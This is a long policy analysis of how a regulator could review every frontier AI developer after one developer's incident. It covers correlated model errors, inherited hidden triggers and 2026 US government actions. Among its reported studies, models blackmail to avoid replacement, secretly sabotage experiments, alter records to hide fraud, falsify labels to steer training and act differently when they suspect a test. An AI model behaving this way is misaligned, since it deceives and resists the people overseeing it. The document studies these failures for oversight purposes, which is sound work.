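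The public may need to know a trade secret to judge a risk, though the worry about disclosing secrets is reasonable. If a model misbehaves because of how its developer scores training tasks, for example, the scoring method is both a trade secret and the cause of the fault. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

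Access on these terms is still valuable. METR drew on private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learn that an informed outsider partly disagrees with Anthropic, even though they can't fully check the reasons.

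Reuters reported that the parties had also discussed barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would do more harm to an industry-wide review, because each team would know only one developer well and nobody could compare two. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting the evidence from every developer itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full audit report in some cases and publishing a shorter or redacted version. In a review, the public version could state whether each developer has the suspected fault and how strong the evidence is, without revealing how the developers train their models.

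Evaluators also depend on developers to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues admit that knowing they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls while drafting and redacting their report, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Anthropic pays the firm that will evaluate it from the inside (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

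*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR, for its members' financial and personal ties to the AI industry. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the group's independence standard can't stop evaluators' hope of future access from influencing their current evaluations. The ties alone don't show that any finding is wrong, and the Hugging Face report was unflattering to OpenAI. The second criticism is stronger, because METR staff describe feeling that pressure. Investigators with a legal right of entry would feel it much less.

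Independent investigators can still make mistakes. The Hugging Face investigators had AI agents produce well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent also played down a malicious change that another agent had tried to make to Hugging Face's code. All of these agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Investigators should at least repeat the main analyses with a different developer's model and read a random sample of transcripts themselves.

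### Four grades of finding

A regulator will often have to act before the evidence is complete, so it should say how strong the evidence is. It could grade the evidence on a four-level scale, separately for each developer and each condition.

| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Suspected | B shares a supplier, method or other feature that could plausibly have produced A's fault |
| Probable | Direct evidence from B, such as a risky configuration or a failed exercise, that nobody independent has checked |
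| Confirmed | A real case at B, or a reproduction in B's own setup, that meets the condition and that someone independent has checked |
| Excluded | For equipment, an independently checked test showing that B doesn't have the fault and records showing that it didn't have it before. For behavior, a large and varied search plus repeated attempts to reproduce the failure, with a stated upper limit on the rate |

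The open connection at Meta would be close to confirmed, because Meta and its supplier both acknowledge it, although no outsider has published a check. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably share a tendency to look for forbidden ways around an impossible task. Investigators have direct evidence of this from both companies, but nobody has published results from running the same exercise on both companies' models. Google's models are only suspected of explaining away signs that a target is real. The main reason for suspicion is that Google's explanation resembles the one Anthropic later revised.

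A developer that builds all its own tests could use its contracts to rule out Irregular's open connection, although it would still have to check its own environments. Ruling out a behavior is harder. After n clean, independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, so 10,000 clean runs are still consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 3,300, which is seven times Anthropic's. A developer with that result should remain classified as "suspected".

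Even a strong finding that a developer does not share the vulnerability depends on some trust in that developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The regulator should therefore publish the finding's grade with the number and kind of test runs behind it, and reopen the question when the developer changes its model or its testing supplier.

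## What experiments show about failures that AI models have in common

If one developer's model has a failure, another developer's model is more likely to have it too, but how much more likely depends on the kind of failure. Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer to an exam question. When researchers tested models from six developers, models from all six hid a fraud, but almost all the secret sabotage of users' work came from one developer's models.

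### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It uses answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
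| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more on the first leaderboard and 2 points more on the second. Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when the two models came from different developers and had different architectures. Frontier developers build the most accurate models, so their models probably share more mistakes than those from the rest of the industry.

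One Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A regulator that saw such a figure would have good reason to ask whether the models were connected.

Random guessing is a low bar, though. A good exam question includes a tempting wrong answer, and two students who have never met will often both fall for it. High accuracy also distorts simpler comparisons, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, deal with the second problem by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

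**Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If the models were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 questions (0.8 × 0.8) and share a wrong answer on about 1.3 (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), for an expected agreement of 65.3%. But suppose they are both right on 70 questions and share a wrong answer on 7, for an observed agreement of 77%. Their similarity is then (0.77 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.34. Two models that are each 95% accurate could agree on 91% of questions and have a similarity of only 0.07, because unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on 90.3%. The full measure also uses the probability each model gave to each option.

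Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The researchers did not establish why, but the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They thought that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it, which is another reason to doubt that architecture is a good criterion for choosing which developers to review.

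In the best successor so far, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and compared all 703 pairs. Goel's measure counts agreement on both right and wrong answers, whereas Tieman and Markou took only the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for how common each wrong answer was among the other 36 models. The remaining excess averaged roughly 0.14 on a scale with a maximum of 1. That is much less dramatic than 60% agreement, and some of it may only reflect that hard questions are hard for every model.

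Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space was saved by compressing two models' answers together, since shared patterns take less space. The excess was 0.167 among the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike. Similarity in meaning barely predicted joint failures. A regulator could run this comparison without any developer's cooperation, but the link is weak, so it should only help decide whom to question first.

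Average correlations also hide large differences between pairs of models. Across 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.90 in a group of frontier models, but a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. A regulator that applied one figure to the whole industry would be badly wrong about some pairs.

One company's model is a less reliable check on another's when both tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a software experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if they failed independently.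 If investigators repeat their analysis with another developer's model and get the same result, that is therefore weaker confirmation than getting the same result with an unrelated method.

None of these figures shows why two models fail together. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), researchers read about 650 partly correct model-written programs. Some faults were concentrated in a few models. For example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with a particular timeout problem, and the strongest models wrote none of them. Programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying fault, so a review that looked only for incidents resembling the one at developer A could miss the same fault at developer B.

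### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In one example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, but mainly if it had started from the same base model as the teacher.

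Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, measured how much the base model matters. They took a million number sequences from a cat-loving version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, and trained two student models on them. The Qwen student named the cat as its favorite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but the gap is large. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the numbers carry traces of how one particular model represents the trait, and that these traces have less effect on a different model.

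Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. Feng and colleagues later found that training the whole model can also pass on the trait, though it may take up to a million examples. Their result is more convincing on this point because they tuned the learning rate separately for each setup.

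Nief also found that one student model named the wolf as its favorite animal in about 50% of answers when the test began with the same standing instruction as its training. Without that instruction, it did so in 13% of answers, close to the 9% of an untrained model. If dangerous traits behave the same way, a regulator could miss an inherited fault by testing the model without the standing instruction used in its training.

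A favorite animal is harmless, but Feng and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Some students picked up this hidden trigger from number sequences as well. They learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text, which a competitor would rarely be able to see. The experiments are therefore a good reason to question companies that have adapted the same open model, but a much weaker reason to suspect that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models inherit faults from each other.

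### Testing for a common ancestor

A regulator can often tell from two models' weights whether one was adapted from the other, without relying on the developer's word. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. Each layer of a model contains thousands of interchangeable units, and their order depends on the random numbers with which training began. An adapted copy keeps the original's order, while a model trained from a separate start has a different one. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the two orders match.

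Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 openly available models, the test identified all 69 related pairs. It worked even on a model that its developers had copied and then trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). Someone could shuffle the units to hide a copy, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that lines the units up first. It gives less exact probabilities but also separated related models from unrelated ones.

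The test has a serious gap for this purpose, because it counts two models as independent even if one learned from the other's outputs or both learned from the same data. Two frontier models could therefore pass the test and still share a fault acquired in either way. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which tries to identify the teacher behind a model, warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs. If that is right, a regulator should ask every developer, not only those under suspicion, whether its models learned from other models' outputs.

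Other tests work without access to the full weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers with those of its supposed parent and uses unrelated models to estimate how often answers match by coincidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) needs some of the parent's training data, which the parent's developer may not want to disclose. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) rebuilds whole family trees from the probabilities that models assign to fixed texts, and picks the right parent 74% of the time under favorable conditions.

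A method that is wrong about one parent model in four is acceptable for choosing which developers to contact, but not for a finding against a company. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool for checking ancestry, treats a false accusation as the worst mistake. That makes sense in a dispute about copying. In a license review, however, a false match might mean a few days of answering questions for a developer, while a missed one could leave a dangerous fault in place. The regulator should therefore probably accept more false matches.

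### The same test at several developers

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with an executive's plans. Leading models from several developers used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2025) reported that in a more extreme scenario, most of the models would take actions that led to the executive's death. If the incident at A had been blackmail, a regulator would have been right to suspect that nearly every other developer's models could do the same.

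The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found much larger differences. It tested models from six developers, usually with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, a model working as a researcher objected to an experiment and had a chance to sabotage it secretly. In another, a company founder wanted help concealing a payment to himself. In a third, the model believed its own company was publishing a misleading safety result. The ranges in the table run from a developer's best model to its worst.

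| Developer | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Altered records to hide the payment | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 0–40% | 0–15% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 65–85% | 0–5% |
| Google | 0–55% | 0–65% | 0–5% |
| xAI | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Moonshot AI | 5% | 85% | 0% |

All six developers had at least one model that altered the records. Secret sabotage was less widespread. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 11 of 20 runs, Moonshot's model did it once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. A regulator that learned of altered records at one developer and wrote to the other five would have found the same failure at all of them, but writing to them about Gemini's secret sabotage would have uncovered only the one case at Moonshot.

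The developer's name did not reliably predict a model's behavior either. Google's three models altered records in 65%, 30% and 0% of runs, and Anthropic's models also differed from one another in the replays of the July 2026 incidents. A review should therefore examine each company's models individually.

Sometimes one company's models share a weakness. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its instructions, after telling them that an honest label would help train future models not to refuse such requests. Five Claude models gave a false label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But the researchers had chosen examples involving AI welfare and mass surveillance, on which Claude models tend to have strong views. Other companies' models might give false labels on different topics.

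The same problem affects the whole comparison. The researchers found their scenarios by testing variations of them on particular models until something went wrong, so they warn against using the results to rank developers. After a real incident, a regulator would similarly start with a scenario in which A's model happened to fail. B's model might pass that scenario but fail a slightly different version. Even if a model never failed in 20 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 15%, by the rule of 3 ÷ n.

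In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared two Claude models with four of its own. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. In tests for scheming, one model from each company, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, had the lowest rates, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 did worse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, but three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI cautioned that each company knew its own models better and had made few adjustments to its tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

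Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has since provided a larger common test, in which two AI auditors put each model through 181 scenarios and three AI judges from different companies scored the 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well overall, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. In an earlier round, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.07 out of 1 for deception and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.01. The ratio of seven to one is more informative than either score, because the scores depend on how many of the scenarios invite deception. Using judges from three companies makes it harder for Anthropic to favor its own models, but Anthropic still chose the scenarios.

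Artificial tests can exaggerate a danger, since researchers look for situations in which models fail. They can also hide a danger if the model suspects it is being tested, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls a key issue. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test, and its blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. But suspicion does not always improve behavior. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test, and in 7 of those 12 it secretly sabotaged the experiment.

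Some attacks on safeguards also work on more than one developer's models. OpenAI tested Claude with conversations that had defeated OpenAI's own models, and some still worked, though Claude resisted slightly better than o3 did.

### From a correlation to a license review

A regulator could use a correlation to estimate the chance that B has A's fault. Suppose each developer has a probability p of having a certain fault, and r is the correlation between having it at A and having it at B. Once the regulator knows that A has the fault, the probability for B is

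**p + r × (1 − p)**

If p is 5% and r is 0.15, the incident at A raises the probability for B from 5% to about 19%. In the earlier example, a $20 million inquiry was worthwhile above 8% and a suspension above 60%. The incident would therefore justify the inquiry, which was not justified before, but not the suspension, which would require an r of about 0.58.

Nobody has measured r for dangerous behavior. The value of 0.15 is close to the excess that Tieman and Markou found on exam questions, though that excess is not quite the same quantity as r. Results from Lynch and colleagues suggest that r varies greatly from one fault to another, so a regulator should try a high and a low value, as the FAA tells its engineers to do.

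Correlated mistakes are therefore a fair reason to send every frontier developer some basic questions. A common ancestor model justifies more specific questions and a request that the developer test its model for the inherited fault, though the developer may have trained the fault away. Neither kind of evidence would rate a developer higher than "suspected" on the four-grade scale for shared vulnerabilities.

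If B's own model failed in the same exercise, that would raise the finding to "probable" and justify demanding that B let investigators try to reproduce the failure in B's setup. Similarly, if an attack has worked on A's safeguards, investigators have reason to try it on B's. But when a model fails in a simulation, its developer may have monitoring that would stop the behavior before it did any harm. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of those outer safeguards for their 2025 exercise, so the results can't show whether either company's products were unsafe to use.

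## What a review may demand, and what protects developers that had no incident

Most demands in an industry-wide review would fall between sending a developer a letter, which requires little evidence, and switching off its models, which requires a great deal. In 2026 the US government restricted models from two AI companies and demanded documents from both, but it did so without a licensing law or published criteria.

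### A scale of seven measures

Suppose developer A has had an incident and developer B has not. The table shows one way to match the demands on B to the evidence that B shares the fault, graded as suspected, probable or confirmed. The time limits are illustrative.

| Measure | Evidence needed if waiting is safe | Evidence needed if serious harm could come within days | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
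| Notice | None | None | No reply due |
| Written answers under oath | Suspected | Suspected | 10 days, or 3 in an emergency |
| Look-back | Suspected | Suspected | First results in 14 days, the rest in 60 |
| Independent test | Probable, or suspected with a poor answer | Suspected | Testers start within 14 days, or 3 in an emergency |
| Temporary limit on one activity | Confirmed | Probable, or suspected if the limit is cheap | Lapses after 30 days unless the regulator renews it |
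| License condition | Confirmed | Use a temporary limit first | 30 days for comment, then a date for each developer |
| Suspension | Confirmed, and B has failed to fix the fault | Probable, and no narrower limit would work | Hearing within 7 days |

After the break-ins during Irregular's tests, a regulator could have asked B who checks that its test machines are sealed, and told B to search its records for break-ins. An independent tester could have given B's model a hacking exercise with an unreachable target. A temporary limit might have stopped B's cyber tests until somebody had verified that the machines were sealed, and a license condition would have made that check a permanent requirement. Suspension would have barred B from developing or selling its models.

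A temporary limit is the hardest of these to judge, because the regulator may have to impose it before it knows whether B has the fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B's test machines have an open internet connection, and that such a connection does an average of $500,000 of harm a day. The expected harm from waiting is then $100,000 a day. If stopping B's cyber tests costs B $50,000 a day, the limit is worthwhile. Withdrawing B's public model might cost $5 million a day, and it wouldn't seal the test machines. The harm and the cost both grow by the day, so the length of the wait doesn't affect either comparison. The regulator should therefore mainly look for the narrowest limit that would stop the harm.

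If B doesn't answer, its silence doesn't prove that it has the fault. B may have lost the records, in which case it should say so under oath and propose another way to check for the fault. But silence shouldn't be cheaper than an answer. The minimum penalty in Senator Warner's bill is $100,000 a day. If answering the regulator cost B $15 million, B would save money by paying that fine for anything less than 150 days. It would work better for the regulator to send independent testers at B's expense after a missed deadline and, if B turned them away, to stop the activity in question until B answered. A knowingly false answer should carry a larger penalty than a late one, or B would have a reason to lie to meet the deadline.

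B should also be free to propose its own fix, as aircraft owners can. For example, if the regulator wants sealed test machines, B might offer a simulated internet instead. B should need approval before using the alternative, but the regulator should have to decide within, say, 14 days, because B may be losing money under a temporary limit while it waits.

The review of B should end when the evidence excludes the fault or an independent tester confirms that B's repair works. If the fault is a behavior, the standard would be a failure rate below a stated threshold. The regulator should then send B a closing letter that lists what it checked and what would reopen the matter. If B has answered everything and 60 days have passed without a decision, the regulator should lose the power to renew a temporary limit. Otherwise, a temporary limit, which needs only weak evidence, could last as long as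 a measure that needs strong evidence.

### Did concern about one company lead to action against another?

The federal government took five notable actions against AI companies between June and October 2026. Only one clearly extended from one company's incident to other companies.

| Action | Whom it affected | Apparent reason | Did another company's incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order, June 12 | Anthropic | A jailbreak of its model Fable 5 | No |
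| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI | The model's own hacking ability | Not established |
| Order to report incidents, October 9 | All AI companies | Anthropic's disclosures | Yes |
| Demands for documents, October 14 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety incidents at AI companies, including these two | Not established |
| Demands for testimony, October 26 | Anthropic executives and people at other companies | The same investigation | Unknown for the other companies |

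The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. American users lost access too, although the order didn't apply to them. The department might have learned that this would happen if it had called the company first.

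In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially stop all their new releases.

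Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. But it objected to withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak, and that objection doesn't apply to asking other developers whether the technique also worked on their models. A notice and a few written questions would have been enough to start with.

Ten days after the order, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that rivaled Mythos. The model met much less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). This suggests that the concern about Anthropic had not spread to every model of similar ability as of June 22.

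Three days later, Axios reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. The timing made the request look like a consequence of the Anthropic case. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to mean that the whole industry faced a new policy and Anthropic had not been singled out. DW described the concerns about the two companies' models as similar.

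A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 itself had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic disabled its models. Another source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

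Officials probably had the same worry about both companies' models, and the fight with Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree to their request. The request differed from a review of a shared fault because neither it nor its stated reason involved checking whether Fable's jailbreak also worked on GPT-5.6. There may still be a stronger link, since the accounts of officials' motives come from anonymous sources.

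OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26 and released the model widely on July 9, after tests by CAISI. A source called this a green light from the government. A White House official denied that, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026) and citing the president's June 2 executive order, which bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, existing or new, to support it. OpenAI also described the preview as voluntary, but said in a public statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default."

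The department lifted Anthropic's restrictions in stages, letting a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and removing the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. These are effectively license conditions, but a competitor couldn't tell from them what it would have to do to avoid the same order.

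In August, five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter that is a good checklist of protections for a developer under review (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection for confidential information, deadlines for decisions, a way to fix the problem, and an appeal. They also wanted consistent criteria for lifting restrictions on developers with comparable models. The administration finalized a voluntary framework for frontier models that month but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

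### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has the power to demand documents and testimony from AI companies. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wanted records about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation had begun that summer.

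Both companies had disclosed incidents of their own, so the FTC didn't need one company's failures to justify questioning the other. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name the companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the FTC was questioning a company that had reported no incident.

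The FTC could in principle review a developer that had no incident, because its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices whether or not there has been an accident. If a developer advertises that its safeguards prevent a certain kind of misuse, and a competitor's similar safeguards have just failed, the agency might reasonably ask what the claim is based on. It would find it harder to pursue a flaw in a test environment that the company had never mentioned to customers.

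The October demands were also much broader than a bulletin about one suspected fault. A 50-page demand suits an agency that is preparing a case and doesn't yet know what the violation is.

Another FTC power, under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, is closer to what the NRC does. The FTC can order companies to answer specific questions in writing, under oath if it chooses, without accusing them of anything, so it could send the same questions to every large developer. But it issues no license that it could suspend or amend if the answers are worrying, and it has few people who could judge whether a model's test environment is secure. Section 6(b) orders would be a workable stopgap for the second measure on the scale but not much use for the later ones.

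### The backfit rule

Even when the NRC has a license to enforce, its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, restricts new demands on the equipment, design, procedures or organization of a plant it has already approved. According to eCFR's *Backfitting*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the agency must normally show in a documented analysis that the demand would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for that plant.

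A demand has to pass both tests. A cheap change that hardly improves safety fails the first, and one that improves safety considerably may still fail the second if it is enormously expensive. The agency considers factors such as the cost of downtime, the risk of making the plant more complicated, the burden on its own staff, and whether differences in a plant's type, design or age make the demand less relevant.

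The NRC doesn't need to weigh costs, however, if a change is necessary to make a plant comply with its license, the agency's rules or the operator's own written commitments. The same is true if a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, and the NRC must always require such a change. It can also redefine what counts as adequate. It must document its reasons for using any of these exceptions, but if the danger requires immediate action, it can act first and document them afterwards. If several methods would achieve compliance or adequate protection, the operator can ordinarily choose among them.

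If AI law had the same exception for written commitments, a regulator could enforce them without a cost analysis. The exception would cover Anthropic's new conditions for outside testers, for instance, if the company had submitted them to its regulator as commitments. Developers might then be more careful about what they promise.

Suppose a regulator wants an outside engineer to check the isolation before every batch of cyber tests, which would cost each developer $3 million a year. Suppose also that a break-in does $1 million of harm on average and that the check prevents 90% of break-ins. Developer B does 200,000 comparable test runs a year. At the rate in Anthropic's first look-back, one break-in per 23,500 runs, B would have about 8.5 break-ins a year, and the check would prevent $7.7 million of harm. Developer C does 10,000 runs a year and would have 0.43 break-ins, so the check would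 prevent less than $0.4 million of harm. The regulator could require the check at B but not at C, unless it decided that no developer's test machines were safe enough without it.

An AI look-back would usually fall outside this rule, because searching old records doesn't change how a developer works. An order to keep every transcript for the next five years would fall within the rule, since it would change the developer's procedures. The NRC treats requests for information separately, under 10 CFR 50.54(f), and has to justify only the burden of answering. A look-back would meet that standard easily if it covered records the developer already had.

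A suspension would be much harder to justify. If B had broken its license, the regulator could invoke the exception for compliance. But an industry-wide review mostly concerns developers that haven't broken anything, so the regulator would have to show either that the safety gain justified the lost business or that B's work did not adequately protect the public. With only a suspicion that B shared the fault, it could normally show neither. It might still succeed if the possible harm were so great that even a small chance of it was unacceptable.

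The rule would need two changes for AI. The NRC's definition covers modifications and additions, and a bare order to stop isn't obviously either, so an AI statute should explicitly apply its test to suspensions. The rule also sets no deadline for the written reasons after an emergency. Anthropic was under restriction for 18 days in June, so a deadline of a week or two could bring the reasons while a restriction like that is still in force.

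The exception for adequate protection carries more risk in AI than in nuclear power. The NRC has decades of rules and decisions that indicate what is adequate, while an AI regulator would start with almost none. That regulator could call nearly any demand necessary for adequate protection and skip the cost test. Courts might eventually stop it, but a developer could lose most of a model's commercial life in the meantime. The regulator should publish what it considers adequate before it first relies on the exception.

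Developers also need this kind of protection for less time than power plants do. A plant keeps its equipment for decades, so a new demand can be very expensive. A regulator that licenses each AI release could often apply a new requirement to the next model instead of the current one. For permanent facilities and test procedures, the protection should be closer to the nuclear rule.

The backfit rule may change. In July, the NRC proposed a package of 17 changes, and Power Magazine lists Part 50, which contains the backfit rule, among the parts affected.

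### What it costs to question a developer that did nothing wrong

The most natural complaint about an industry-wide review is that developer B, which had no incident, must do extra work because of developer A's mistake. Answering a letter costs little. If the reply takes 140 hours, as the NRC estimated for its bulletin on cracks, and each hour costs $200, B spends $28,000. A look-back for past incidents costs more, but Anthropic found its first three within a day of starting to search. B may also benefit by learning of a danger without having an accident itself.

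The heavier measures are harder to defend on these grounds. If an independent test clears B, B should not be charged for it. Charging A instead would give developers a reason to hide incidents, so a fund that all licensees pay into is probably the fairest way to cover the bill. A developer that had recently passed an independent test for the same fault could also skip the new one, which would reward developers that looked for problems early.

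Publicity can harm a developer even when the questions take little work to answer. The FTC sent its demands for testimony the day Anthropic was pitching its stock offering to investors. Curi reports that the company had already warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. If a regulator sends the same letter to every developer on the same day and publishes it, nobody has reason to think worse of a developer that had no incident for receiving one. In this respect, a review of everyone can harm a developer less than an investigation of that developer alone. It also makes singling out a company they dislike harder for officials.

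Companies may also report less if each report starts a review. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, similarly argues in a May 2026 issue brief that companies will "rationally limit what they share" with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the government. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but its reasoning is sound.

An industry-wide review raises the chance that somebody will discover a concealed incident. Suppose reporting an incident costs A $20 million in investigations and bad press, while getting caught concealing one costs $100 million. A has a financial reason to conceal the incident as long as its chance of getting caught is below 20%. In July, Irregular's notices to its customers revealed several companies' incidents within days, and compulsory look-backs at suppliers and competitors would reveal incidents more often.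 If these look-backs raised A's chance of getting caught from 10% to 40%, concealing the incident would cost A more on average than reporting it.

This reply works for break-ins, which leave victims and logs outside the company, but much less well for near misses that nobody outside could notice. For those, the regulator could promise not to fine or suspend a developer over an event it reported promptly and honestly, while keeping the power to require repairs. Information that a company shared only with its peers could also be exempt from automatically starting a review, although the incident itself should still count if it met the ordinary threshold.

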